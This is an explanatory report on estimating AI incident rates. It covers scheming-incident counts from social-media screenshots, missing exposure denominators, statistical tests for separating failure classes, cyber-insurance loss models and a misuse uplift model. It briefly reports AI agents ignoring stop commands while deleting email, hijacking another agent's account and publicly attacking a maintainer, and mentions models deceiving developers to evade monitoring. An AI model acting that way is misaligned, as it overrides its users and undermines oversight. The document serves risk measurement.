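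The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the developers or users did not intend. It counts "scheming-related" incidents, a wider category that includes misaligned behaviour without concealment and concealment without misalignment. A post scores 5 if a transcript or screenshot makes scheming or something like it more plausible than an ordinary error, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the credibility is in doubt. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9.

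In a typical case, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while ignoring repeated commands to stop. Another agent lost its access to the chat service Discord and took over a different agent's account to continue posting. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. These are cases of loss of control in the broad sense, and the study found no catastrophic ones. (What minor cases can reveal about severe ones is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

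Scheming is hardest to distinguish from malfunction in the most harmful incidents on the list. One coding agent deleted an entire production system containing two and a half years of student submissions, and another caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that a poor grasp of instructions or consequences might explain such cases better than scheming. These incidents may therefore belong in the malfunction model, and mislabelling them would distort the severity estimates for both classes.

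The reliability of the scoring is also uncertain. Two experts scored 52 posts, and their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. But the researchers chose these posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas only about one in 200 of the posts that Claude scored for the study reached the threshold. If Claude wrongly accepted one ordinary post in a thousand, about 183 of the 895 reports, or a fifth, would be false. A test on 52 posts could not detect an error rate that low.

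### A fivefold rise and a summer doubling

The number of incidents grew from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3. False reports would probably increase roughly in line with the posts, so they can't easily explain the much larger rise in incidents.

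The rise was also far too large to be random variation in the daily counts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues do not choose between the remaining explanations. Agents may have become more prone to disobey, more people may have been using them for longer tasks, or users may have become better at recognising such behaviour and posting evidence of it. Companies released several more agentic models during those months, which could have had all three effects.

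Later figures come from press reports. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The Insider's Russian-language report, *ИИ-модели все чаще выходят из-под контроля пользователей*, gives the exact July figure as 338, for the 30 days from 9 July to 7 August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) puts the total for the year so far at more than 1,600 and says software developers had posted most of the cases.

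The July period had 11.3 incidents a day, only 13% more than the 10.0 a day in the last month of the study (319 incidents in 32 days), five months earlier. June must have been well below the level of February and March. A model that extended the growth between October and March would have predicted more than 2,000 incidents for the July period, about six times the actual number, while one based on the growth from June to July would predict that the class doubles every month. Comparing the study with the July period assumes that the Observatory's method stayed the same, which the press reports don't discuss.

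### Why the counts cannot be added

If an analyst filled the gap in the news-based lists by adding the Observatory's 698 incidents, the share of loss of control would depend mainly on which news list they chose. The added incidents would make up 32% of the total with the MIT export and 7% with the OECD's list.

The lists also differ in timespan. The Observatory's study covers five months, while the AI Incident Database has self-driving incidents going back to 2014. The news-based lists contain events that journalists found worth reporting, usually after some harm. The Observatory finds events through screenshots that users post on X, and it counts the behaviour even if the harm was trivial. A company whose confidentiality rules forbid its programmers to post screenshots will hardly appear in the Observatory's list.

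The records also overlap. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found a small fraction of their incidents in the AI Incident Database, so adding the two totals would count those incidents twice. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) overlaps in a more unusual way, because the monitor's software turned a news story about the Observatory's July figures into a single incident covering all 300-odd cases.

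An analyst can still use each list for the class it covers best, as long as they convert the separate results into expected harm before combining them. That conversion requires a rate, and calculating a rate requires a measure of exposure.

### The missing denominator

The number of reports in any list is a product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents reported

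A rise in reports can come from any of the three. US self-driving cars are the clearest example, because the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, requires companies to report crashes above a certain threshold, which keeps the reported share fairly stable. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports and estimated the miles driven:

2024: 537 incidents ÷ 57 million miles = 9.4 per million miles
2025: 1,021 incidents ÷ 187 million miles = 5.5 per million miles

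Reports of self-driving incidents nearly doubled in a year, but miles driven more than tripled, so reports per mile fell by about 40%. A news story that gave only the number of incidents could be accurate and still hide the fact that each mile had become safer.

The 2025 mileage is the weakest input because the industry association's figures stopped in May. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up the mileage that Waymo, the largest operator, had announced. They took Waymo's share of the industry to be the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using 68% alone gives about 137 million miles for 2025 and a rate of 7.5, while using 49% gives about 233 million miles and a rate of 4.4. The rate falls in both cases, and it would have stayed level only if the cars had driven about 108 million miles.

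No comparable calculation is possible for the Observatory's cases. Suppose that agents carried out three times as many tasks in the last month of the study as in the first, and that users became 1.7 times as likely to post good evidence of a case. Reports would then have grown 5.1-fold with no change in behaviour, so the observed 4.9-fold growth would mean that the rate per task had fallen slightly. If the number of tasks had grown by only half, the rate would have nearly doubled. Both task growth figures are invented, and the study gives no basis for choosing between them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that measuring the tendency to scheme would require counting the interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not.

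### Attempts to supply one

Mengesha and colleagues handle missing exposure data by grading the evidence. The analyst uses direct measurements where they exist, then combines partial sources, then asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. For self-driving cars, they assign a weight of 91% to the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell.

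Incident records are a poor basis for estimating the risk of misuse. For fraud with cloned voices, the only workable denominator was the general population, which hardly changes from year to year, so any increase in the number of attacks will look like an increase in the danger of each exposure. The number of people fraudsters approached would be a much better denominator, but it is harder to estimate.

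Abraham and colleagues divided the number of incidents reported in the news by California's official autonomous mileage. They counted 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The crash reports gave a rate of 9.4 per million miles for 2024, more than five times as high, for much the same technology. The two estimates cover different periods and regions, and some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, but much of the gap probably arises because most minor crashes never reach the news. The news-based rate fell slightly over the four years, but the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27). A news-based rate might be usable for tracking a trend, but multiplying 1.67 per million by next year's miles would badly underestimate the number of crashes.

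They also tried to include severity by giving each of their 75 self-driving incidents a weight of 1, 3, 10 or 50. The weighted series rose faster than the simple count (p = 0.078 against p = 0.775), so incidents might be becoming more serious while their number stays flat.

The ratings behind the weights are too crude to support that conclusion. They measure national-security impact, and 72 of the 75 incidents were rated negligible or minor. One of the three rated more serious was not a crash, but concerned directions from the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. No incident received the top weight, although people died in a Tesla in 2016 and in a collision with an Uber test car in 2018. If those two incidents had each received a weight of 50, they would account for more than a third of the total weight and would weaken the upward trend, because both happened early in the series.

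The broadest attempt comes from insurance. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built an index of incidents and an index of usage for advanced general-purpose AI, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages four series: AI Incident Database entries, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures and Anthropic's disclosures. The usage index averages user numbers, messages, tokens (the units of text that models process) and companies' spending. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

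Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 cases. This shows that the result doesn't depend on any single series, but it can't rule out an error shared by most of them. If the proportion of incidents that reach the public had fallen to a fifth in two years, the ratio would have fallen just as much without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents. But a fall that large would be drastic, so some real improvement in safety per use seems likely.

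The size of the improvement is much less certain. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only 12.5%. That comparison covers one year instead of two, and better detection may have increased the moderation figures.

The contents of the incident index are a larger problem for modelling the classes separately. Its company disclosures mostly concern misuse and include attempts that the company blocked, and its lawsuits include copyright claims, which fit none of the three classes. An 80% fall in the index is compatible with a rising rate of loss of control, because incidents in which agents disobey their users contribute very little to any of its four series.

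### What reporting laws and company disclosures add

Three laws will produce records that don't depend on journalists or on X. Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply only to a few frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues summarise the events the two state laws cover as catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control.

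The laws' definitions of incidents do not match the three classes. The EU defines a serious incident by its outcome, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so both misuse and malfunction can qualify, and someone would still have to separate the two. California's definition includes loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither an agent that empties a user's inbox nor an ordinary deepfake fraud would qualify.

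For rate models, these laws will therefore add the most data on severe incidents in each class, where the existing lists have the least. Analysts outside government may see little of this data, because the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports and the two state laws do not require public disclosure. Any published counts will also need careful interpretation, because a new duty to report immediately raises the share of incidents that are reported. A jump in loss-of-control reports in 2027, for example, could be due entirely to New York's law taking effect.

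OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures on misuse. Both report how much material they have referred to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse cases. Anthropic also reports how many accounts it has banned, and OpenAI reports how often it has moderated content on its own initiative. The numbers are large, but they depend heavily on company policy. For example, when OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared chats, it removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80% of the own-initiative moderation in its 2024 figures, and Trout and colleagues had to exclude them.

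Disclosures of this kind would be more useful for loss of control, where outsiders have no exposure figures. California's self-driving record is informative because the state collects miles driven as well as collisions and penalises companies that fail to report. The equivalent figures for agents would be the number of tasks run and the number in which the agent overrode an instruction. Only the companies that develop or run agents have the logs to count both.

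## How do analysts decide whether two kinds of failure need separate models?

Two kinds of failure need separate models when treating them as one kind would change a figure that somebody will act on, and there is enough evidence to estimate both. Analysts can often tell whether the first condition holds from how the failures arise. When they can't, statistical tests help, but the best-documented test, from nuclear risk assessment, compares only failure rates. Two classes of AI failure can have equal rates and still need different models.

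### Differences that justify a split

Analysts usually consider separate models because the failures have different mechanisms. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort AI failures into four levels: a component gives a wrong output, an agent runs its working loop badly (for example by retrying without limit), an agent acts beyond its authority, or errors spread through a network of agents and weak oversight. A severe incident may involve several levels at once. Pan and colleagues find all four in recent security tests in which agents got out of the test environment and affected real systems. So a difference in mechanism is a good reason to look for differences in the numbers, but it isn't a substitute for finding them. Federal hydrologists reached the same view about floods with different causes.

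A difference in exposure is a more decisive reason to use separate models. Crashes are measured per mile and frauds per person approached, so analysts can't fit a common rate to both, and they don't need a test to show this.

Trends can differ even when exposure is the same. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the rate of breaches exposing more than 50,000 identities had stayed roughly constant since 2005. But hacking incidents exposing more than 10,000 identities grew by 8% a year, and those exposing more than a million grew by 19% a year. A single flat trend for all large breaches would have hidden this growth. Because the size thresholds differ, these figures don't show how much the other kinds of breach declined. Publicity can also make trends appear to differ, so Abraham and colleagues include Google search data in their model to separate public attention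 from risk.

A difference in severity between two kinds of failure matters most when analysts don't know which kind occurred. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) considers 1,062 breaches a year whose size nobody disclosed. Earlier research had put the median at 383 records for negligent breaches and 3,141 for malicious ones. Multiplying each median by 1,062 gives about 407,000 records if all the breaches were negligent and 3.3 million if all were malicious, so the assumed class changes the total about eightfold. Neither total is a good estimate, because a few enormous breaches can outweigh all the others, and a median doesn't capture their size.

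The last difference is in how the failures respond to safeguards. Pan and colleagues list drift monitoring as a control for models whose inputs have changed. For agents that take unsafe actions, they list minimal permissions with an independent check on each action. A pooled model would give a wrong estimate of the effect of a control that works on only one class, so this difference can justify separate models even if the two classes have had identical rates, trends and losses so far.

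### The chi-squared test of equal rates

When exposure is measured in the same unit for two or more groups, an analyst can test whether the groups also have the same rate. Idaho National Laboratory's *Pooling*, a help page for software that analyses failures at nuclear plants, explains the usual method. The groups are sources of data, such as plants, systems or years, and source i has nᵢ events in an exposure of tᵢ.

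1. Assume that all the sources have the same rate, and estimate it by dividing all the events by all the exposure: r = Σnᵢ ÷ Σtᵢ.
2. Multiply this rate by each source's exposure to get the number of events to expect there: eᵢ = r × tᵢ.
3. Measure how far the actual counts are from the expected ones: X² = Σ (nᵢ − eᵢ)² ÷ eᵢ.
4. Compare X² with the chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of sources minus one, because the data have already supplied the common rate. If X² is above the 95th percentile, reject equal rates at the 5% level.

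Dividing by eᵢ in the third step relies on the Poisson assumption that the variance equals the mean. Each term therefore compares a squared gap with the squared gap that chance alone would produce on average. If the rates are equal, X² will be close to its degrees of freedom.

A large X² shows that the sources differ, but not which ones are responsible. To help identify them, the software reports a Pearson residual for each source, (nᵢ − eᵢ) ÷ √eᵢ, which is positive if the source had more events than expected. A source with a residual above about 2 or below about −2 is worth examining further.

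With few events, X² does not follow the chi-squared distribution closely. The software gives a mild warning if any expected count is below 1.0 and a stronger one below 0.5. The test also ignores the order of the sources. If the sources are years, a steady rise and a random scatter of the same counts give the same X². Idaho National Laboratory recommends a test designed for trends in that case.

A similar test applies to equipment that either works or fails each time it is needed. It compares failures and successes rather than events and exposure time, so it would suit an AI agent with a known number of completed and failed tasks.

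### Four self-driving fleets

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when a car leaves autonomous mode. These are not crashes, and most involve no harm. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, along with the miles driven. Their figures can be used to test whether the companies had equal rates, though they did not run that test themselves. Dividing each company's disengagements by its rate gives about 2.70 million miles for Waymo, 1.28 million for Cruise, 191,000 for Pony AI and 98,000 for Zoox. The pooled rate is 0.112 disengagements per thousand miles.

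| Company | Events | Rate per 1,000 miles | Expected events at the pooled rate | Residual | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 302.7 | −4.5 | 20.4 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 143.9 | +0.8 | 0.7 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 21.4 | +4.7 | 21.7 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 11.0 | +14.2 | 201.7 |

X² is about 244 on 3 degrees of freedom, far above the 95th percentile of 7.8, so the four companies clearly did not share one rate. Zoox accounts for more than four fifths of X² with 2% of the miles. Without Zoox, X² falls to about 42 on 2 degrees of freedom, still far above the 95th percentile of 6.0.

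Cruise's residual is close to zero because its rate happens to lie near the pooled average, which Waymo's miles dominate. This doesn't make the pooled rate a sound estimate for Cruise. If Waymo had driven less, the average would have been higher and Cruise's residual would have been negative.

The test also doesn't explain the differences. Zoox could have had worse software, harder streets or more cautious test drivers. Pan and colleagues point out that a disengagement depends on a human decision, and that disengagement counts leave out dangerous driving that nobody interrupts. An analyst should give each company its own disengagement rate, but the differences are no reason to conclude that there are four kinds of failure.

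### When counts vary more than a Poisson process allows

The test finds differences too often if the counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than Poisson counts would. Pan and colleagues checked for this by fitting a trend to each company's monthly counts, with miles as the exposure. They squared the gap between each actual and fitted count, divided it by the fitted count, added up the results, and divided the sum by the residual degrees of freedom. The result, φ (phi), is about 1 for Poisson counts. A value of 2 means that the counts have twice the Poisson variance.

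| Company | Change in rate per month | Slope on the log scale | Standard error, corrected for φ | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | −0.021 | 0.016 | 2.03 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | −0.072 | 0.012 | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | −0.146 | 0.042 | 2.99 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | +0.008 | 0.023 | 1.12 |

The correction multiplies each standard error by √φ. It makes little difference for Cruise, which was clearly improving, or for Zoox, whose rate was flat over a short period of testing. For Waymo, the ordinary Poisson standard error is 0.011, which puts the slope almost two standard errors below zero and looks like weak evidence of progress. After the correction, the slope is only 1.3 standard errors below zero, and Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should keep monitoring rather than report an improvement.

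The same problem affects the test of equal rates. If all the counts have a variance of φ times their mean, X² is about φ times too large, even when the rates are equal. With four sources and equal rates, the test would wrongly reject equality about 27% of the time if φ is 2 and 46% if φ is 3, instead of 5%. A rough correction is to divide X² by φ. Using Pony AI's φ of 2.99, the highest of the four, reduces the disengagement statistic from 244 to 82, which is still far above the 5% significance limit. φ would have to exceed 31 to bring the statistic below that limit. The correction can matter more for a smaller statistic. An X² of 12 on 3 degrees of freedom is significant at the 1% level without the correction, but not even at the 5% level if φ is 2.

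Dividing by φ adjusts for the extra variation without explaining it. Pan and colleagues suggest that incidents may have clustered in some months, or that the fleets and routes changed. The cars within one fleet may also have had different rates. An alternative is to use the negative binomial distribution. For a mean of μ, its variance is μ + μ²/θ, so the excess grows with the mean. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* found that this distribution described six-month counts of hacking incidents well.

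Overdispersion can be a sign that a class contains a mixture of rates and needs splitting. It doesn't show where to split the class, because a mixture of safe and unsafe cars can produce the same φ as a mixture of easy and difficult months.

### Classes with equal rates

The chi-squared test is designed to compare rates of one kind of event across several sources, such as disengagements at four companies or pump failures at ten plants. Misuse and malfunction are different kinds of event, and the test can't compare their rates if they have different units of exposure. Even if they share a unit, the result may be irrelevant to whether they need separate models, because two classes with equal rates now may have one rate rising and the other falling.

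Suppose a company's agents carry out the same number of tasks in each of two years, with these invented incident counts:

| Class | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Malfunction | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Over the two years, both classes have 60 incidents for the same number of tasks, so the X² statistic for a test of equal rates is zero. The yearly total is constant at 60, so a pooled model would predict 60 again. If misuse incidents double again and malfunctions halve again, there will be 90 incidents next year, 80 of them misuse.

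The useful comparison here is a trend interaction, which measures whether the trend depends on the class. The analyst fits

log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + a + b × time

with a separate a for each class, first with one slope b for both classes and then with a slope for each. In this small example the comparison amounts to a chi-squared test on the four cells of the table. With no difference in trend, every cell would have 30 incidents, and X² is 4 × 10² ÷ 30 = 13.3 on 1 degree of freedom, against a limit of 3.8.

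The self-driving companies' slopes also differ. A test comparing all four with their weighted average, using the corrected standard errors, gives a statistic of about 18 on 3 degrees of freedom. Individual pairs are harder to tell apart. For example, Pony AI's rate fell by 13.6% a month and Cruise's by 7.0%, but the difference between their slopes is only 1.7 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

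Analysts need to compare severity separately, because incident counts don't show how bad the incidents were. They can compare two sets of losses directly with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which calculates the share of losses below each dollar amount in both sets and finds the amount at which the two shares differ most. They can also fit one loss distribution to all the losses and a separate one to each class, then compare the fits.

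### Likelihood ratios and AIC

Separate models always fit past data at least as well as a common one, because they have more parameters to adjust. A fair comparison has to allow for that. The likelihood ratio statistic is

LR = 2 × (ln L for the separate models − ln L for the common model)

where L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting version of a model. If the common model is correct and there are enough data, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of extra parameters. The method works for rates, slopes and loss distributions, provided that the common model is a special case of the separate ones.

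The Akaike information criterion (AIC) gives each model a score of 2k − 2 ln L, where k is its number of parameters, and analysts prefer the model with the lowest score. Separate models therefore score lower than a single model when LR is more than twice the number of extra parameters. For the disengagement rates, LR is about 139 with three extra parameters, so the model with four rates scores about 133 points lower than the model with one. Overdispersion inflates LR as it does X², but dividing LR by the largest φ still leaves about 47, well above the threshold of 6.

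### Separate loss models for cyber insurance

Cyber insurers have the same classification problem with many more records. In *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023), Chong, Linders and colleagues used Advisen's commercial database to study policies with a separate limit and deductible for each type of incident. They sorted 84,373 US incidents into four types, but only 3,978 (less than 5%) had a known loss.

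| Type | Incidents | Known losses | Median loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 51,315 | 2,016 | $28,572 | $4.6 million |
| Data breach | 26,492 | 610 | $202,500 | $11.8 million |
| Fraud and extortion | 4,464 | 1,137 | $137,817 | $11.9 million |
| IT error | 2,102 | 215 | $194,850 | $5.0 million |

Chong and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the six pairs of types. Every test rejected the hypothesis that the losses came from the same distribution, with p-values of at most about 0.00003. They concluded that each type needs its own loss model. They then compared four families of distribution within each type. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, fitted best by AIC for every type.

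The AIC comparison supports the choice of the log-normal but not the split, because Chong and colleagues do not report the AIC of a single log-normal fitted to all 3,978 losses. That model would have two parameters and the separate models have eight, so the split would have a lower AIC only if the likelihood-ratio statistic were above 12. The published parameters are also unsuitable for reuse, because they imply that fraud has the lowest median loss of the four types, whereas privacy violations have by far the lowest in the data.

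The known losses may also be unrepresentative. A loss is on record for about 25% of the fraud and extortion cases but only 2% of the data breaches. If breach losses are recorded mainly when they are large, some of the difference in recorded losses between the types comes from disclosure and not from the incidents. AI incident lists have the same weakness.

In *Cyber Risk Taxonomies*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about severity with data from the same vendor. They tested whether knowing the type of incident improves forecasts, rather than whether past losses differed by type. They fitted a model to five years of losses, used it to predict the distribution of losses in the following year, and repeated this for each year from 2013 to 2021. All the models included company characteristics. Seven also used a classification of incidents. Of the two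 benchmarks, one used no classes and the other used four classes assigned at random.

On the score that gives most weight to large losses, only two of the seven classifications beat the model without classes at the 5% level, and only two beat the random classes. Advisen's detailed types beat neither. Malavasi and colleagues recommend that insurers use incident types to model frequency but not severity.

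The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. With thousands of losses, a test can detect differences between types that are small compared with the spread within each type. Data breach losses, for example, range from $1 to $4 billion. Malavasi and colleagues also modelled only losses above a threshold, which rose from $65,000 to $456,000 over the period, so much of the difference between the medians in the table above would not affect their results. Only one classification beat both benchmarks. It has four types (privacy, data breach, phishing and skimming, and security incidents) and is quite similar to the one Chong and colleagues used. Its advantage over using no classes has a p-value of about 0.01, which is modest evidence given that seven classifications were tested.

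A lack of data explains some of the negative results but probably not those for large losses. Malavasi and colleagues simulated losses from a model in which the classes mattered. The score that weights all losses equally never detected this, even with 5,000 losses, whereas the score that emphasises large losses detected it every time with 100 losses. They estimate the equally weighted score would need another 40 to 50 years of real data. The test on real data used 1,380 losses, so it should have found an effect of the simulated size in the large losses.

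The evidence on frequency favours separate models more, though it is weaker than Malavasi and colleagues' summary suggests. Models with incident types differed significantly from the model without them in four of the nine years. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) adds that once a company's characteristics are known, the number of incidents of one type does little to predict the number of another. An insurer can then fit each frequency separately without losing much information. But in a simulation that Pan and colleagues describe, errors in one part of a self-driving car's perception system caused errors in other parts, and models that treated the parts as independent fitted worse.

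For AI failures, the cyber results suggest deciding whether classes need separate rates and whether they need separate severity models as two different questions, because two classes can have their own rates and still share a loss distribution. But the cyber types all describe organisations' losses in dollars, and AI classes may differ more from each other than the cyber types do. For example, a distribution fitted to fraud losses contains no information about injuries from crashes.

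### What a split costs

Every split leaves fewer events for each estimate. For a Poisson count of n, the relative standard error of the rate is about 1/√n, or 32% with 10 events. Splitting those events into classes of 4 and 6 raises the error to 50% for the smaller class and 41% for the larger.

A test will seldom show whether such a split was worthwhile. Suppose the two classes have the same exposure and one has twice the rate of the other. With 10 events in total, the chi-squared test rejects equal rates only if the events divide 9 to 1 or 10 to 0, which happens about 10% of the time. It would miss even a threefold difference three times out of four. Detecting the twofold difference 80% of the time would take about 70 events. The nuclear software would give no warning here, since the expected count in each class is 5. Its warnings concern whether X² follows the chi-squared distribution,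 not whether the test has enough power to detect a difference.

The method of estimation also affects a test's statistical power. A study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission simulated pairs of data sets with different distributions of failure rates and recorded how often a likelihood ratio test detected the difference. With samples of only 10, how often it did so depended partly on the method analysts used to estimate the distributions.

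A non-significant result from a short list of failures is not evidence that two classes share a rate. An interval for the ratio of the rates is more informative. With 6 events against 4 and equal exposure, the ratio is 1.5 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 7, so the data are compatible with equal rates and also with a sevenfold difference.

Pooling can still be the better choice when the rates differ, because a slightly biased estimate may be closer to the truth than a very noisy one. Let m₁ and m₂ be the true expected counts of two classes with equal exposure. Separate estimates have no bias, and their squared errors add up to m₁ + m₂ on average, the sum of the two Poisson variances. A pooled model assigns half the total to each class. This halves the combined variance but adds a bias of half the difference to each estimate:

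separate: m₁ + m₂
pooled: (m₁ + m₂)/2 + (m₁ − m₂)²/2

Pooling gives the smaller error whenever (m₁ − m₂)² is less than m₁ + m₂. With 10 expected events in total, pooling is better until the split reaches about 6.6 to 3.4, a ratio of 1.9. With 100 events, separate models become better at a ratio of 1.2, and with 1,000 at a ratio below 1.1. As more events accumulate, analysts may therefore need to replace a single rate with separate ones within a few years, even if the failures still arise in the same way.

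At the break-even point, X² for the two classes averages about 2. AIC also favours separate rates once LR exceeds 2, whereas a 5% significance test requires LR to exceed 3.8. The usual significance test therefore sets too high a threshold for splitting the classes if the analyst wants accurate estimates.

Clustered incidents provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If every fraud campaign produces ten incidents, φ is about 10, and comparing 40 incidents with 60 is in effect comparing 4 campaigns with 6. The uncorrected X² is 4.0, which is just significant, but dividing it by φ gives 0.4, which is not.

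This calculation treats all errors in the counts as equally important, but a board may care about some more than others. In the earlier example, there were five loss-of-control incidents, and a noisy separate estimate for them was more useful than a precise average that obscured them.

### An order of decisions

The checks that need no data should come first, because they can make the rest unnecessary.

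1. Establish which figure the decision depends on. If it is next year's total number of incidents and the mix is stable, one rate is enough.
2. Choose the classes from their mechanisms and safeguards, and write a rule for doubtful cases, before comparing the counts. An analyst who tries twenty meaningless ways of dividing a list should expect one of them to pass a 5% test.
3. Compare the units of exposure. If they differ, fit separate rate models.
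4. If the unit is the same, estimate φ, then compare a common trend with separate trends by likelihood ratio or AIC, correcting for φ.
5. Decide about severity independently of the rates. Keep one loss distribution unless separate ones predict new losses better or one class can cause a kind of harm that the other can't.
6. If a class is too small for these comparisons, calculate the final figure both ways. Use the simpler model if the decision stays the same. Otherwise keep the class separate with a wide interval, and look for outside evidence or use partial pooling.

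Among the board's three incidents, the third step is enough to separate the self-driving crash from the deepfake fraud. If the company also has an accounting agent that sometimes pays the wrong amount, those errors are harder to separate from the other agent's file deletion, because exposure is measured in tasks for both. With only a handful of incidents of each kind, the analyst couldn't distinguish them by trends or losses and would have to calculate the figure both ways, with one shared model and with separate models. If the board wants to know whether to pay for tighter permissions, the two results will probably differ. Tighter permissions could have prevented the deletion, but the accounting agent needs permission to make payments and would still sometimes get the amount wrong, so the analyst should model the two classes separately.

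## How is a rate model built for misuse and for malfunction?

Malfunctions usually increase with use. If a fleet drives twice as many miles on the same roads with the same software, it should have about twice as many crashes. Misuse is less closely tied to total use. A gang planning a fraud may need only one account with an AI service, and the yearly number of frauds depends on how many gangs there are, whom they target and how often they succeed. Defences also affect the two classes differently. Fitting one car with better brakes doesn't make other cars crash more, but if a company starts confirming payments by phone, the gang may pick a different company or learn to fake the call.

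Analysts can estimate a malfunction rate from recorded failures and exposure. Failed misuse attempts mostly go unrecorded, so to estimate a misuse rate, analysts have to identify the steps an attacker must take and estimate each one from crime statistics and expert judgement.

### The parts of a misuse model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method in six steps.

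1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. For cybercrime this gives 560 combinations, so the analyst drops the implausible ones and the near-duplicates and keeps a small representative set.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
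3. Estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose a measure of AI capability for each factor, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The change is called uplift.
6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty into a distribution of yearly harm.

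The expected harm is a product:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of its necessary steps. For an attack with three steps, the analyst multiplies the chance of the first by the chance of the second given the first, and then by the chance of the third given the first two. If a step can be done in two independent ways, with chances of 0.2 and 0.1, an attacker who can try both completes it with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If trying one way rules out the other, the analyst uses the chance of the way the attacker picks.

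Splitting an attack into more steps makes each step easier to estimate but adds room for error, because a detailed list of steps will miss some of the ways real attackers succeed. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting a step once an expert can estimate it or there are data on how often the whole step succeeds.

Experts review the baseline before anyone adds AI to it. To test whether a reviewer would simply accept the numbers, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and small errors would be harder to notice than deliberate ones.

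The fifth step connects the model to AI. For each factor, the experts see about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten, and estimate the factor for attackers who have that system. They give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Then they discuss the answers as a group and revise them individually. The result is a curve relating benchmark scores to attack factors, which an analyst can use for a new AI system without asking the experts again.

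### A worked example

Suppose gangs try to trick companies into paying false invoices. All the numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Chance of reaching an employee who can pay | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of persuading the employee | 0.1 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of moving the money before anyone stops it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
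| Loss per success | $30,000 | $36,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly harm | $3.0 million | $16.2 million | 5.4 |

Without AI, the gangs make 10,000 attempts a year and succeed in 1% of them, or 100. With AI, they make 20,000 attempts and succeed in 2.25%, or 450. No single underlying factor grows by more than 60%, but together they raise the expected harm more than fivefold. These totals cover every victim, so one company's board would count only the attempts aimed at that company.

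Logarithms show how much each factor contributes, because they turn the product into a sum. The higher chance of success accounts for 48% of the growth, the extra attempts per gang for 28%, the extra gangs for 13% and the larger losses for 11%.

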